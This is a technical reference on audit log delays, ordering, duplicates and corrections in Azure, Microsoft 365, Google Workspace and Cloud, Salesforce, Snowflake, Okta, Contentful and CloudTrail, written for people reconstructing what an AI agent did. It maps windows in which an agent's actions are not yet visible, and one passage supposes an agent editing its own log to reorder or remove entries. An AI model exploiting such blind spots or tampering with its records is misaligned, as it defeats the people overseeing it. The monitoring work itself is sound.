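Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, separates its records roughly as CloudTrail separates management events from data events. The *activity log* records actions on a customer's resources from the outside, such as creating or deleting a virtual machine. *Resource logs* record what happens inside a resource, such as a database. Both can go to Azure Monitor.

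According to the Azure in China edition of Microsoft's Azure Monitor guide, activity log events take 3 to 20 minutes to become available for analysis and alerts. Resource logs usually take 3 to 10 minutes, depending on the service. Azure SQL Database and Azure Virtual Network, for example, provide their logs every five minutes, so batching causes much of their delay, as it does in CloudTrail.

These ranges can change. In October 2024, Microsoft gave a delay of 30 seconds to 15 minutes for Azure's metrics and logs together. By February 2026, it had raised the upper end to 20 minutes. An alert rule set to look back 15 minutes under the older guidance could miss events that arrive within the newer range.

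Microsoft's guide also gives a much smaller figure, an average of less than 10 seconds to ingest log data, but this covers only the time after the data reaches Azure Monitor. An activity log event that took 20 minutes would have spent almost all of that time before it arrived. Customers can check this in their own logs by comparing three Azure Monitor timestamps. The time of receipt minus the event time is how long the event took to arrive, and the time of storage minus the time of receipt is how long Azure Monitor took to process it.

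Madireddy (2024), a moderator on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, wrote that Azure Monitor ingestion usually takes between 20 seconds and 3 minutes but can take up to 24 hours when there is a large backlog or a network problem. Madireddy added that Microsoft has no specific service level agreement for ingestion times under heavy load. Secureworks uses a lookback of up to four hours for the activity log because Microsoft can publish or correct entries retroactively.

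### Copilot and agent events

On its audit search page, Microsoft gives no separate delay for events from Copilot, its AI assistant. According to Microsoft, the audit log records how, when and in which service users interact with Copilot, along with references to the files Copilot accessed. These records go into the unified audit log, so Microsoft's general statement about delays covers them.

It is unclear whether Copilot counts as a core service, because Microsoft names Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams only as examples. If it does, its events typically arrive after 60 to 90 minutes. Otherwise they may take longer, and Microsoft gives no upper limit. A customer could measure the delay in its own organisation by asking Copilot a question at a known time and searching for the audit record every few minutes.

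An agent from another company leaves different records. If it uses an employee's account to delete a SharePoint file, the deletion is an ordinary SharePoint event and should arrive about as quickly as the others. The agent's requests may also appear in the Graph activity logs, and its sign-ins in the Entra ID logs.

Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, which looks for signs of compromised accounts, also offers risk detections for agents through a beta API. Secureworks checks this feed every five minutes, but Microsoft first needs time to assess the agent's behaviour, and Secureworks gives no figure for that delay.

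### Documented delays and commitments

| Log | Documented delay | Does Microsoft promise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unified audit log: Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive, Teams | Typically 60 to 90 minutes | No, Microsoft explicitly declines to commit |
| Unified audit log: other services | May be longer, without a figure | No, Microsoft explicitly declines to commit |
| Unified audit log: Copilot | No separate figure | No, the general statement applies |
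| Content blobs | Up to 12 hours for the first; no figure in the API reference for later ones | No guaranteed maximum for notices, according to Secureworks |
| Entra ID sign-in log | No figure on the current latency page; Microsoft's instructions, as quoted by ogmini, advise waiting 5 minutes | No commitment on the latency page |
| Entra ID audit log | No figure on the current latency page | No commitment on the latency page |
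| Last sign-in on an Entra ID user profile | Up to 24 hours | No commitment on the latency page |
| Microsoft Graph activity logs | Within 30 minutes in most regions, up to 2 hours for some events | No commitment in the overview of these logs |
| Azure activity log | 3 to 20 minutes | No commitment in the Azure Monitor guide |
| Azure resource logs | Usually 3 to 10 minutes | No commitment in the Azure Monitor guide |

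## Delivery delay in Google Workspace, Google Cloud and other online services

Google still publishes a table of delivery delays, which it calls "lag times", for 35 logs in Google Workspace, the suite that includes Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. Microsoft withdrew a similar table in 2022. Google's figures apply both to the search pages in the administrator's console and to the Reports API, through which programs download events.

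### Lag times in Google Workspace

These are the main figures as of July 2026:

| Kind of event or report | Lag time |
|---|---|
| Drive, Gmail, Chat, Meet, administrators' actions, use of Google's AI assistant Gemini, logins | A couple of minutes |
| Changes to user accounts | Tens of minutes |
| Calendar, Groups | Tens of minutes, sometimes a couple of hours |
| Tokens | A couple of hours |
| Cloud Search | Up to a few hours |
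| Most usage and security reports | 1 to 3 days |

A single agent session can produce events in several of these rows. Suppose an agent sends an email, moves a meeting and adds a colleague to a mailing group at 2 p.m. The email should appear in the log at about 2:02 p.m., but the other two events may not appear until 2:30 p.m. or even 4 p.m. Someone who searched at 2:15 p.m. would probably find only the email and could conclude that the agent did nothing else.

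Google does not explain why the logs differ or specify what share of events arrives within the stated time. It warns that there is a small chance some events will take longer, and that in rare cases it may never report an event.

The reports in the last row are summaries, such as the number of files that users edited. If an agent changed thousands of files on Monday, the Drive report might not include them until Thursday, while the individual Drive events would have been available within minutes. Google also says that a search over a long period can take so long that its newest results are out of date by the time it finishes, so it recommends short time ranges for monitoring.

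### Why the token delay matters for agents

Under the OAuth standard, an agent can act for a user without knowing the user's password. The user approves an application, Google issues it a token, and the application presents the token when it requests the user's data. According to Google Cloud's *Audit logs for Google Workspace*, the token log tracks which users use which third-party applications and records each time someone authorises an application to reach data such as contacts, calendars or Drive files.

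Suppose an employee approves a new agent at 2 p.m. and the agent deletes 40 Drive files at 2:02 p.m. The deletions should appear under the employee's account at about 2:04 p.m., but the token event that records the approval may not appear until about 4 p.m. For almost two hours, a reader who relies on the token log could assume that the employee deleted the files by hand, although a Drive event may contain some other clue to the application.

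The delay matters less if the employee approved the agent last week, because the approval is already in the log. But if the employee approved several applications, the log's reader needs the recent token events to tell which one was active.

The token log also records when someone revokes a token. If an administrator revokes the agent's token at 2:10 p.m., the log may not show it until after 4 p.m. The Drive log is a quicker check, since new deletions would appear there within minutes if the agent were still working.

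How long a reader should wait is slightly uncertain. Google's table lists a lag of a couple of hours for token events and a lag of up to a few hours in a separate row labelled "OAuth", with no explanation of the difference.

### The changed figure for logins

On 5 March 2026, Google listed a lag of up to a few hours for login events. By 16 July it had changed this to a couple of minutes and left the other lag times in the table unchanged. Google may have sped up delivery between those dates or corrected a figure that was already out of date. Either way, an employee's login should now appear long before the record of a token that the employee approved straight afterwards, because the token record can still take hours.

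A sample record in Google Cloud's guide to these logs fits the older figure. It describes a failed login at 16:16:57 one day in September 2021, which Google Cloud's log store received at 17:51:25, about 94 minutes later. This is only one event, and Google may have chosen or edited it for reasons unrelated to its timing.

Panther, which sells security monitoring software, gives another example in *Why do I experience delays in parsing Google Workspace events*. An event happened at 22:39:39 on 5 December 2022, and Panther processed it at 01:11:00 the next day, 2 hours 31 minutes later. This is a vendor's example, not a measurement of typical delay. Panther does not identify the kind of event, so readers cannot tell which row of Google's table applies. The delay would be unremarkable for a login or token event but about 75 times the stated lag for a Drive event.

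Panther attributes the delay to Google. However, Panther's *Why do I see high latency on some of my log types* explains that the company calculates latency by subtracting the event time from the time its own software parses the event. The 2 hours 31 minutes therefore include any time Panther took to collect and process the event.

### Copies of Workspace events in Google Cloud

Customers can also export Workspace events to BigQuery, Google's database for analysing large datasets. Until May 2022, Google copied the events once a day, and they could be up to three days old. According to Google's *Export log data in near-real time to BigQuery* (2022), the export now takes less than 10 minutes, although at launch the faster export was available only with certain Enterprise and Education subscriptions. The 10 minutes presumably cover only the export, because a token event that takes two hours to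 reach Google's own log cannot reach BigQuery sooner.

A customer can instead share Workspace logs with Cloud Logging, Google Cloud's log store. Google Cloud's list of the logs shared this way includes administrators' actions, groups, logins and tokens, but not Drive or Gmail. A customer who reads only Cloud Logging would therefore receive the slow token events but not the fast Drive file events.

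The documented delay can also differ between Google Workspace and Google Cloud. For sign-ins through SAML, a standard that lets people use one company login for many applications, the Workspace table lists a delay of a couple of minutes. According to the Google Cloud guide, entries usually appear within an hour.

### Google Cloud's own audit logs

Google Cloud divides its audit logs roughly as CloudTrail does. Admin Activity logs record changes to the configuration of resources. Data Access logs record requests to read configuration and user requests to create, change or read data. Each entry has a `timestamp` for when the event occurred and a `receiveTimestamp`, which pub.dev's *receiveTimestamp property* defines as the time when Cloud Logging received the entry. Subtracting `timestamp` from `receiveTimestamp` gives most of the delivery delay, but leaves out the time Cloud Logging takes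 to store the entry before anyone can read it.

In a sample from Google Cloud's *Calculate Spanner streaming and partition request latency*, Cloud Logging received the record of a database query just under one second after the event time. In 2019, Google Cloud's product page for *Cloud Audit Logs* advertised delivery within seconds.

Google gives more cautious advice to customers who build alerts. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot log-based metrics*, the two timestamps can be minutes apart, and alerts should allow for an ingestion delay of up to 10 minutes. Google's example is a program that writes an entry every 7 minutes to show that it is still running. An alert for a missing entry should cover at least 24 minutes, which is two 7-minute intervals plus the 10-minute delay. With a shorter period, a late entry alone could set off the alert. The 10 minutes are a planning figure for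 all log entries, and Google does not guarantee that audit events will arrive within that time.

A log-based metric, which counts entries that match a filter, can take another 10 minutes to include an entry that is already visible in the log. It never counts an entry that arrives more than 24 hours after its event time, so a count of an agent's deletions could omit some that are in the log.

According to Google Cloud's *View logs routed to Cloud Storage*, Cloud Logging saves entries to Cloud Storage, Google's file store, in hourly batches, and the first entries can take two to three hours to appear. Each file name gives the hour in which the events happened, whereas CloudTrail's folders give the date of publication. An event from 08:50 that Cloud Logging receives at 09:10 goes into a separate 08:00 file for late entries, so a program has to read both kinds of file. Even a one-second delay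 would put an event from 08:59:59.5 in the file for late entries.

Cloud Logging can have long delays too. *Google Cloud MAJOR*, a third-party archive of Google's incident reports, contains Google's account of a fault that began on 17 April 2022 and lasted 20 hours 41 minutes, longer than Cox's slowest CloudTrail event took to arrive. During the fault, customers who kept their logs in the `us-central1` region or in global storage may have been unable to see recent entries. According to the preliminary analysis, a surge in errors slowed the checks that Cloud Logging makes on each log's storage settings, which created a backlog of entries.

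Google also sells tools that search the logs for threats, and these add their own delay. Google Cloud's *When to expect findings in Security Command Center* gives a delay of generally less than 15 minutes between the writing of a log entry and a finding by the Event Threat Detection service. For Google SecOps, which collects security logs from many providers, *Understand data availability for search* gives 2 to 15 minutes from ingestion until an analyst can search for an event, with an average of about 5 minutes 30 seconds. This average is the sum of steps listed as taking "less than" 30 seconds, 3 minutes and 2 minutes, so it looks more like an upper estimate for ordinary conditions.

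### Hourly and daily files in Salesforce

Companies keep customer records in Salesforce and can download event log files of activity there, such as updates to a contact or exports of a list. Salesforce generates log data as soon as an event happens but makes it available much later. It produces daily files during off-peak hours the next day, so it tells customers to expect a delay of at least one day. An event typically appears in an hourly file three to six hours after it happens, and sometimes later.

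Grouping events by the hour explains only a small part of that delay. An event at 2:02 p.m. comes 58 minutes before the hour ends but typically appears between 5:02 p.m. and 8:02 p.m. Salesforce attributes the remaining delay of at least two hours to event delivery and final processing.

Panther notes that certain Salesforce plans allow exports only once a day, so customers on those plans must wait for the daily file. If an agent exported a customer list on Monday morning, the company could not read the event before Tuesday.

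Salesforce creates a file for a given hour and event type only if at least one such event occurred, so a missing file may mean that nothing happened, as with CloudTrail. More events can also arrive for an hour that already has a file. Salesforce then adds another file with a higher sequence number, according to its *Differences Between Hourly and 24-Hour Event Logs*. *Query or View Hourly Event Log Files* advises programs to look for files by creation date, which catches late files for hours already read. Salesforce also suggests contacting its support team if no files appear for 24 hours.

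### Views in Snowflake

Snowflake is a service for storing and analysing large sets of data. Agents can query it in SQL, and customers can read the history of those queries in tables called views. According to Snowflake's *Account Usage*, the Account Usage views are between 45 minutes and 3 hours behind, while the corresponding views in another set, the Information Schema, have no delay.

The delay arises because Snowflake has to extract the data from its internal metadata store, according to the Chinese edition of Snowflake's *Account Usage*. The slower views can still help an investigator because they go back a year, compared with between seven days and six months for the Information Schema, and include deleted objects. If an agent deleted a table, the Information Schema would no longer list it.

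Suppose an agent reads a column of customers' email addresses in Snowflake at 2:02 p.m. The Account Usage view of past queries should contain the query by 2:47 p.m., since its maximum delay is 45 minutes, according to select.dev, a vendor's blog about Snowflake. The blog adds that data often arrives much sooner. An investigator would use access history to find out which data the agent read, since it links each user and query to the tables and columns involved, according to Snowflake's *Access History*. Snowflake says an aggregated version of this history in Account Usage can be up to three hours late, so the columns might not appear there until 5:02 p.m.

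Large companies often have several Snowflake accounts, and the Organization Usage views cover all of them. In June 2026, Snowflake's *Organization Usage* gave a delay of less than 15 minutes for access history in these views, 5 hours for aggregated query history and 24 hours for some other views. An investigator with access to these views might therefore see which columns the agent read, well before the aggregated history for its own account is up to date.

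Snowflake shortened many of the longer delays in August. According to its *Improved data freshness for ORGANIZATION_USAGE premium views* (2026), most of the premium views, which customers read through a special organisation account, now have a typical delay of about 3 hours. Many previously took up to 24 hours, so older guides may still recommend that investigators wait a full day.

### Services described as near real time

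Okta manages logins for other companies' applications, so its log can show when an agent's account signed in or gained access to a new application. Okta's *System Log* describes the programming interface for this log as "near real-time" but gives no figure for the delay.

In November 2022, an Okta customer measured the effect of late events by comparing two collectors that read the same log, one every minute and the other every two hours (p8eko, 2022, *'Delayed' events from 'System Log' API*). The customer matched events by their identifiers and found that the faster collector had missed more than 2% of the events that the slower one received. At that rate, a collector that polled every minute would miss about one event, on average, in an agent session with 50 Okta events.

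The comparison does not show exactly how late the missed events were. It comes from one customer, and a fault in the faster collector could also have caused some of the losses. Okta's documentation, as p8eko quotes it, describes delays as "rare but possible". That is hard to reconcile with the 2% figure unless the collector left almost no time for events to arrive.

Much longer delays may be possible. In *MAX delay of events for system logs polling*, a thread on Okta's developer forum, a developer reported receiving events more than 24 hours old from Okta's preview environment, which customers use for testing. The developer asked whether the same could happen in the live service, because their program discarded events older than 24 hours and would have ignored these.

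Contentful, which stores text and images for websites and apps, announced a feature in August 2026 that delivers events to a customer's own storage within about five minutes, according to *Introducing near real-time audit logs*. The older daily logs remain available. The delay is close to CloudTrail's, but customers have much less time to repair a broken connection. *Near real-time audit logs* describes delivery as best effort and warns that Contentful permanently discards undelivered logs after 24 hours of continued failure. Contentful emails the organisation's owners and administrators when delivery fails. If a bucket breaks on Friday evening and the customer discovers it on Monday, CloudTrail can still deliver the weekend's events, but Contentful's faster feed will have lost some of them.

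### Delays and their causes by service

| Service and log | Documented delay | Cause given by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace: Drive, Gmail, administrators, Gemini, logins | A couple of minutes | None |
| Google Workspace: Calendar, Groups | Tens of minutes, sometimes a couple of hours | None |
| Google Workspace: tokens | A couple of hours | None |
| Google Workspace: most reports | 1 to 3 days | None |
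| Google Cloud: Cloud Logging | Allow up to 10 minutes when setting alerts | Late arrival and storage of entries |
| Google Cloud: files in Cloud Storage | 2 to 3 hours before the first entries appear | Hourly batches |
| Salesforce: hourly files | 3 to 6 hours, sometimes longer | Event delivery and final processing |
| Salesforce: daily files | At least 1 day | Files produced off-peak the next day |
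| Snowflake: Information Schema | None | Not applicable |
| Snowflake: Account Usage | 45 minutes to 3 hours, depending on the view | Extraction from the internal metadata store |
| Snowflake: Organization Usage, premium views | About 3 hours for most, longer for some | None |
| Okta: System Log | "Near real-time", without a figure | None |
| Contentful: near real-time audit logs | About 5 minutes, best effort | None |

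## Events that arrive out of order, twice or revised

A late event usually arrives after newer events. AWS warns that CloudTrail log files "aren't an ordered stack trace" of calls, and Microsoft does not guarantee the order of events in its content blobs either. LevelBlue, whose software reads the blobs, tells customers that they may see events out of sequence.

One reason events arrive out of order is that separate servers record them. When an agent works in AWS's Ohio and Sydney Regions, CloudTrail writes separate files for each Region, and nothing puts the two sets of events into a single order before they reach the customer's bucket.

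Batching adds to the disorder because each batch closes at its own time. Suppose the agent makes a call in Ohio at 14:02:00, when the Ohio buffer has four minutes left, and another in Sydney at 14:02:30, when the Sydney buffer has one minute left. If Cox's buffer model is right, the Ohio event arrives at 14:06:00 and the Sydney event at 14:03:30, so the reader receives the second event two and a half minutes before the first.

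Audit events can arrive hours after they occur. According to AWS's *CloudTrail log file examples*, each log file's name gives the minute of delivery, but the file can hold records from any earlier time. A file with `20150801T0210Z` in its name reached the bucket at 02:10 on 1 August 2015 but could contain an event from the previous afternoon.

Sorting events by event time removes the disorder that batching and late delivery cause. The sorted order may still differ from the order in which the agent acted, because of what event time measures and how precisely CloudTrail records it.

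### What the event time measures

Because CloudTrail's event time marks the completion of a request, a quick request can overtake a slow one that the agent sent first:

| Request | Agent sends it | S3 completes it | Event time in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a large file | 14:02:10.2 | 14:02:13.7 | 14:02:13 |
| Delete another file | 14:02:11.0 | 14:02:11.2 | 14:02:11 |

When the events are sorted by event time, the deletion comes before the copy, although the agent requested the copy first. This reversal can happen only when requests overlap, as they can when an agent runs several tools at once. An agent that waits for each response before sending the next request completes its calls in the order it sends them.

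Calls that finish within the same second cause a different problem, because the log gives them the same event time. Two of AWS's sample records, one for creating a user and one for adding a user to an administrators' group, have the time 21:25:09. These samples come from different accounts, but one agent could easily make both calls within a second. AWS's *Understanding the CloudTrail Lake event schema* specifies whole seconds for events that customers send to CloudTrail Lake from outside AWS, and Microsoft's sample blob also uses them. If an agent makes ten calls in one second, their event times are consistent with all 3,628,800 possible orders.

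Each host uses its own clock, so clock differences can reverse the recorded order of events even when the agent waits for each response. Suppose the first call finishes at 14:02:10.90 on a host whose clock is 0.2 seconds fast, and the second finishes at 14:02:10.98 on a host whose clock is right. The log records the first call at 14:02:11 and the second at 14:02:10.

It is possible to work out how far apart two event times must be before their order is certain. Suppose CloudTrail drops the fraction of a second, no request takes longer than D seconds, and no host's clock is wrong by more than ε seconds. The agent must have sent the earlier-stamped request first if the two event times differ by at least:

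```
D + 1 + 2ε seconds
```

D allows for a slow request, the 1 allows for the missing fraction of a second, and 2ε allows for two clocks that are wrong in opposite directions. AWS does not publish a value for ε, so a reader has to assume one. If requests take up to five seconds and clocks are accurate to half a second, the gap must be at least seven seconds. If an agent waits for every response, D drops out and two seconds are enough. In either case, event times alone cannot establish the order of ten calls made within two seconds.

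Microsoft Graph's activity logs are easier to sort in one respect, because they record when Graph received each request. If the agent in the table had sent its copy and deletion requests through Graph, the log would normally list them in the order the agent sent them.

### Identifiers, states and version numbers as evidence of order

Some records contain evidence of order that does not depend on a clock. When a call creates a resource, the service usually generates an identifier for it, and CloudTrail stores the service's response in the field `responseElements`. In AWS's sample record for the creation of a key pair, for example, this field contains a `keyPairId`. If another request includes that identifier, the agent almost certainly sent that request after the call that created the key pair, whatever the event times are.

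Suppose an agent creates a server, attaches a disk to it and labels it, and all three events are timestamped 14:02:11. The attachment and label events both refer to the new server's identifier, so the creation came first, which leaves two of the six possible orders. If the agent sent the attachment and label requests at the same moment, there is no order between them to recover.

Credentials can be used to order events in the same way. AWS records the identifier of the access key used for a request in the `userIdentity` field. If an agent creates an access key and then uses it, every request made with that key must have come after the key was created.

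A name that the agent chose is weaker evidence. In AWS's samples, the record for creating the user Richard contains his name and a `userId` that AWS generated, but the record for adding Jane to a group identifies her only by name. If an agent deleted and recreated a user called Jane, the name alone would not show which of the two users the agent had added to the group.

CloudTrail stores no response for read-only calls. If an agent lists the files in a bucket and then deletes the ones it found, `responseElements` is empty for the list call, so the log may show both calls without showing that the first led to the second. This matters for agents because they often act on what they have just read.

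The recorded state of a resource can help establish the order of events if the reader knows where it started. AWS's sample records for EC2 include the state of each server before and after a call. One shows a call that stops two servers, which go from "running" to "stopping", and another shows a call that starts two servers, which go from "stopped" to "pending". If both records concerned the same servers, the stop could have come first, or the servers could have started, reached "running" and then been stopped. An investigator who knows that the servers were running when the session began can rule out the second order.

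Version numbers are a simpler way to order changes. AWS numbers successive versions of a customer's permissions policy v1, v2 and so on, so two changes to one policy have a clear order even within the same second. S3 can also keep old versions of a file, but its version identifiers are arbitrary strings that show which version a request created or deleted, not which came first. Version numbers also order changes to one resource only, so they don't show whether those changes came before or after the agent's other actions.

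The most direct evidence of the order of requests is a sequence that the calling program keeps. If the program numbers each request before sending it and saves the returned request ID next to the number, the reader can put the CloudTrail events in the program's order without using their timestamps. If the connection breaks before the response arrives, the program has a number for that request but no ID, and the reader has to compare the request's details instead. The sequence also depends on the program recording it correctly, and an agent that can edit its own log could reorder or remove entries.

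### How Okta and Google Cloud order their results

Okta sorts the same log in two different orders, depending on whether the request has an end time, according to *System Log API*, a thread on Okta's developer forum. A request with only a start time, which Okta calls a polling request, selects and sorts events by when Okta stored them. A bounded request, with both a start and an end time, selects and sorts them by when they were published, which corresponds to the event time.

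A participant in the thread *System Log API* asked Okta for events from 09:46:46 onwards on 4 May 2020 and received one published at 09:46:45.108, almost nine-tenths of a second earlier. The event had presumably reached Okta's store after the requested start. A reply explains that Okta does not guarantee that events pass through its system in the order they occurred. User16681662815109981047 reported a similar problem on Okta's support site, in *system logs api doesnt work as expected when used with since parameter*. The answer explained that polling requests use the storage time so that they do not skip delayed events.

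Bounded requests have the opposite weakness, because a late event falls into a window that the customer may already have read. In *API getting okta system logs sometimes updates are missing* (2021), a customer who set both a start and an end time and read the log about 30 seconds after an update sometimes found an event missing from the middle of the results. The customer had expected events to appear in the log in order. Late storage would explain the gap. It may also explain why the fast collector in p8eko's comparison missed events, although p8eko's post does not confirm the cause. A polling request is therefore the safer way to collect Okta events, and a bounded request is useful later for viewing them in order of event time.

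Google Cloud's call for listing log entries sorts them only by event time, either oldest or newest first, according to a description of the logging interface in Chromium's code repository. A late entry therefore appears among older entries that the reader may already have seen, not at the end of the list.

Google Cloud timestamps can have up to nine decimal places, as in Google Cloud's example `15:01:23.045123456`, so ties should be much rarer than in CloudTrail. The extra digits do not make a clock more accurate. If two machines' clocks differ by a millisecond, the last six digits cannot show which of their events came first.

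When two entries in the same log have the same timestamp, Google Cloud orders them by `insertId`, each entry's identifier. This order stays the same from one search to the next but does not always match the order of the actions. Bharath (2021), in *How to correlate log entries coming from CloudSql*, asked how to match entries from a database log when several queries had the same timestamp. Igor Peshansky replied that the identifier's structure is opaque and that its values follow the order of entries only within one resource. If an agent changed two databases at the same recorded instant, the order of the two entries in a search result would not show which change came first.

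EventBridge does not guarantee the order of events, according to an answer in *even bridge how it works*, a thread on AWS's public forum. A program that responds to users being created and deleted has to handle a user's deletion arriving before the creation.

### Why one action can have several records

Duplicate records have several causes, and the cause determines how to recognise them. Sometimes the provider delivers an event twice, as CloudTrail's at-least-once delivery allows. AWS divides the events that its services send to EventBridge into "best effort" events, which may occasionally go missing, and "durable" events, which arrive at least once. AWS warns that after an event arrives, EventBridge may in rare cases also run the same rule or call the same program more than once.

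In *same cloudtrail event triggering using eventbridge rule lambda function many times*, a customer on AWS's public forum reported that one CloudTrail event sometimes started a program several times. The accepted answer described this as normal. The repeated runs do no harm if the program revokes an agent's access, but if it counts deletions, the count will be too high.

Microsoft 365 duplicated audit events generated in Exchange, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive between 28 and 29 July 2021. Microsoft attributed the problem to a configuration issue in a notice that HANDS ON tek's *Duplicate logs in Microsoft 365 Audit* reproduces. The duplicates appeared in both audit log searches and the Office 365 Management Activity API, so customers could not find them by comparing the two. Petri's *Duplicate logs in Microsoft 365 Audit Log Search* reproduces the same notice, in which Microsoft told customers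 that they did not need to do anything.

The notice did not state how many duplicates there were or whether the copies had the same identifier, so it was unclear whether discarding events with repeated identifiers would correct a count. An investigator who counted an agent's SharePoint deletions on those two days could have got too high a number even if the collector worked correctly.

A second cause is a collector that reads the same period more than once, usually as part of a lookback. If it requests the past 24 hours once an hour, it receives each event about 24 times. With Microsoft's feed, the collector can avoid downloading some of the copies by checking the `contentId` of each blob it is notified about against those it has already downloaded.

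Customers can also cause duplicates by setting up several trails. AWS allows five trails per Region so that, for example, developers, security staff and auditors can each have their own copy of the log. If the customer loads all the copies into one log system, each management event may appear up to five times. AWS's *Why did my CloudTrail cost and usage increase unexpectedly?* explains how to find the overlap on the bill. The first copy of management events is free, and the metric `PaidEventsRecorded` counts the additional copies.

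Some customers create this overlap on purpose when they replace their accounts' separate trails with one trail for the whole organisation, because deleting the old trails first could lose events. AWS's *Moving from member account trails to organization trails* notes that running both costs more because AWS delivers an additional copy. Anyone counting events from the changeover period has to allow for that copy.

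Having several trails can duplicate some events more than others. AWS delivers events from global services, such as IAM, which manages users, to every trail that includes them. Suppose a customer has a single-Region trail in each of four Regions, all including global services. If an agent creates one user and starts one server, the combined logs contain four records of the user's creation and one of the server's start. A reader could wrongly conclude that the agent spent most of its time on permissions. AWS advises customers with several single-Region trails to consider including global services in only one.

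Duplicates can also appear in searches of the event history. *duplicate events in batch of 50 while fetching audit data*, another question on AWS's forum, describes them in the results of the `LookupEvents` call. The answer suggests that several trails had recorded events from global services. That explanation is doubtful because the event history does not need a trail, but it makes sense to check these results for repeated event IDs too.

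#### One action reported to two accounts

CloudTrail sometimes sends two events for one action because the action involves two accounts. In AWS's example, Alice owns a key in KMS, AWS's service for encryption keys, and lets Bob, who has a different AWS account, use it. When Bob encrypts something with the key, CloudTrail sends one event to his account and another to Alice's.

The two events have different event IDs, so a reader who combines the accounts' logs and discards repeated event IDs will keep both. They have the same `sharedEventID`, which marks them as reports of one action. `recipientAccountId` contains Bob's account number in one event and Alice's in the other. If the key's owner and its user are the same account, CloudTrail sends one event without a `sharedEventID`.

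Both events are worth keeping because Alice may need to know who used her key, but a count of the agent's actions should include each `sharedEventID` only once. Companies often run an agent in one account and keep shared keys or data in another, so a combined log may contain many such pairs.

The `sharedEventID` field has a different meaning in CloudTrail Insights, which reports unusual activity. There, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for Insights events for trails*, it links the event that marks the start of an unusual period to the event that marks its end, so discarding either event would lose the start or end time.

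AWS's own sample shows why `sharedEventID` matches start and end events more reliably than their position in the file. It contains a start event from 02:51 followed by an end event from 00:22 on the same day. Their `sharedEventID` values differ because they belong to different periods of unusual activity. Pairing them because they are adjacent would give a period that ended two and a half hours before it began.

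### How to tell a second deletion from a duplicate record

Suppose the log contains two records of the deletion of `q2-summary.csv`. Both report success, and both have the same event time. They could still be two real requests, because S3 normally also reports success when a program deletes a file that is already gone. In CloudTrail, the identifiers usually settle the question:

| What happened | Event ID | Request ID | Other clue |
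|---|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail delivered one event twice | Same | Same | None needed |
| The collector read one log file twice | Same | Same | Same file name |
| Two trails recorded one request | Probably the same | Same | Files from different trails |
| Two accounts received events for one action | Different | Probably the same | Same `sharedEventID` |
| The agent sent two requests | Different | Different | None needed |

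AWS does not specify whether copies of an event from two trails have the same event ID. A customer can check by finding the same request ID in both trails' logs and comparing the event IDs. The request ID is better for matching copies because the service that receives the request generates it before any trail is involved. For events without a request ID, the customer has to rely on the event ID and other details.

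Two requests with different IDs can come from a single decision by the agent. If S3 deletes a file but the response never reaches the agent's program, the program may automatically send the request again. S3 gives the second request its own ID, and CloudTrail records two successful deletions. Only the program's own log can show that the second request was an automatic retry.

For Microsoft 365, the usual key is each record's `Id` field, which Microsoft defines as uniquely identifying the record. However, Tyrrell (2022), in *Search-UnifiedAuditLog returns records with duplicate ID fields*, exported the unified audit log one hour at a time, at least 24 hours after the events, and found pairs of records with the same `Id`. Most pairs had identical contents, but a few did not.

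The two records Tyrrell published both describe a failed sign-in at 08:06:42 on 14 November 2022. They differ only in the type of request, `SAS:BeginAuth` in one and `SAS:EndAuth` in the other, and look like the beginning and end of one authentication step. Tyrrell masked most of each identifier, but the `Id` starts with the same three characters as another field, `IntraSystemId`. Microsoft may therefore have used an identifier for the whole sign-in instead of creating one for each record. This is a guess from three characters, and nobody replied to Tyrrell's post.

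A single customer's report is too little evidence to tell how often this happens, but the possibility makes discarding records by `Id` alone risky. A safer collector discards a record only if its `Id` and entire contents match those of a record it already has. If the contents differ, it keeps both so an investigator can decide whether they describe one action.

Google Cloud treats log entries as duplicates if they are in the same project and have the same timestamp and `insertId`. It removes duplicates from the results of a single query but does not guarantee to remove them from exported logs. A search of the log could therefore return 40 deletions while the exported files contain 42. If the two extra entries match others on all three values, 40 is the correct number.

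Google Cloud can also write two different entries for one action. When a program creates a virtual machine, one entry may mark the start of the operation and another its end. Each can contain details that the other lacks, but counting every entry would make it look as if the program had created two machines.

### Corrections to events already in the log

A record can also change in meaning after it arrives because the provider adds to it or corrects it. CloudTrail uses the `addendum` field for this purpose, with one of three reasons:

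| Reason | What went wrong | Is there an earlier event? |
|---|---|---|
| `DELIVERY_DELAY` | Heavy network traffic, a connection problem or a fault in CloudTrail held up the event | No |
| `SERVICE_OUTAGE` | An outage prevented a service from logging events to CloudTrail | No |
| `UPDATED_DATA` | A field in an earlier event was missing or had an incorrect value | Yes |

An event marked `DELIVERY_DELAY` or `SERVICE_OUTAGE` is normally the first record of its action, so the reader should count it like any other. An event marked `UPDATED_DATA` concerns an action that is already in the log. It contains the missing information and three further fields, which list the changed fields and give the request ID and event ID of the original. A correction to the invented deletion from the beginning of this reference might contain:

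```json
{
  "eventID": "c41d7e90-8a35-4f62-b7d8-19e05c3a6f27",
  "addendum": {
    "reason": "UPDATED_DATA",
    "updatedFields": "requestParameters",
    "originalRequestID": "7F3A91C2D04E5B68",
    "originalEventID": "3b0c6c1e-52d7-4a8f-9e11-6d2f0a7c9b44"
  }
}
```

The separate field for the original ID suggests that the correction is a new event with its own event ID. Removing duplicates by event ID would then leave both records, and a simple count would give two deletions. To avoid this, a reader has to use `originalEventID` to find the original, combine the two records and count them once. CloudTrail does not deliver events in order, so it is safest to assume that the correction could arrive before the original. A collector that finds no original should keep the correction and look again later.

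It also helps to keep the original event unchanged alongside its correction. Suppose the original lacked its request parameters, and a correction arrived two hours later with the name of the deleted file. A rule that watches for deletions of financial reports would have missed the original, so the customer needs to run the rule again on the correction. An investigator who later asks why nobody responded sooner can see from the original that the log did not yet contain the file's name.

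AWS does not say how often delays or corrections occur, but customers can count the events with an `addendum` field in their own logs. The count would include only delays and errors that AWS noticed and marked. For events that customers send to CloudTrail Lake from outside AWS, a correction refers to the original by `originalUID`, the identifier that the customer's application gave the request, instead of `originalRequestID`.

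Microsoft corrects some records after publishing them, as in the Azure activity log, but it has left errors in the unified audit log. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Sad Case of Truncated Office 365 Audit Events* (May 2019), the log had stored incomplete records of group creations and updates since early July 2018. Microsoft was not going to fill in the missing parts, even for customers whose plans kept records for a year. For customers whose plans kept them for 90 days, the 2018 records had already expired when the article appeared.

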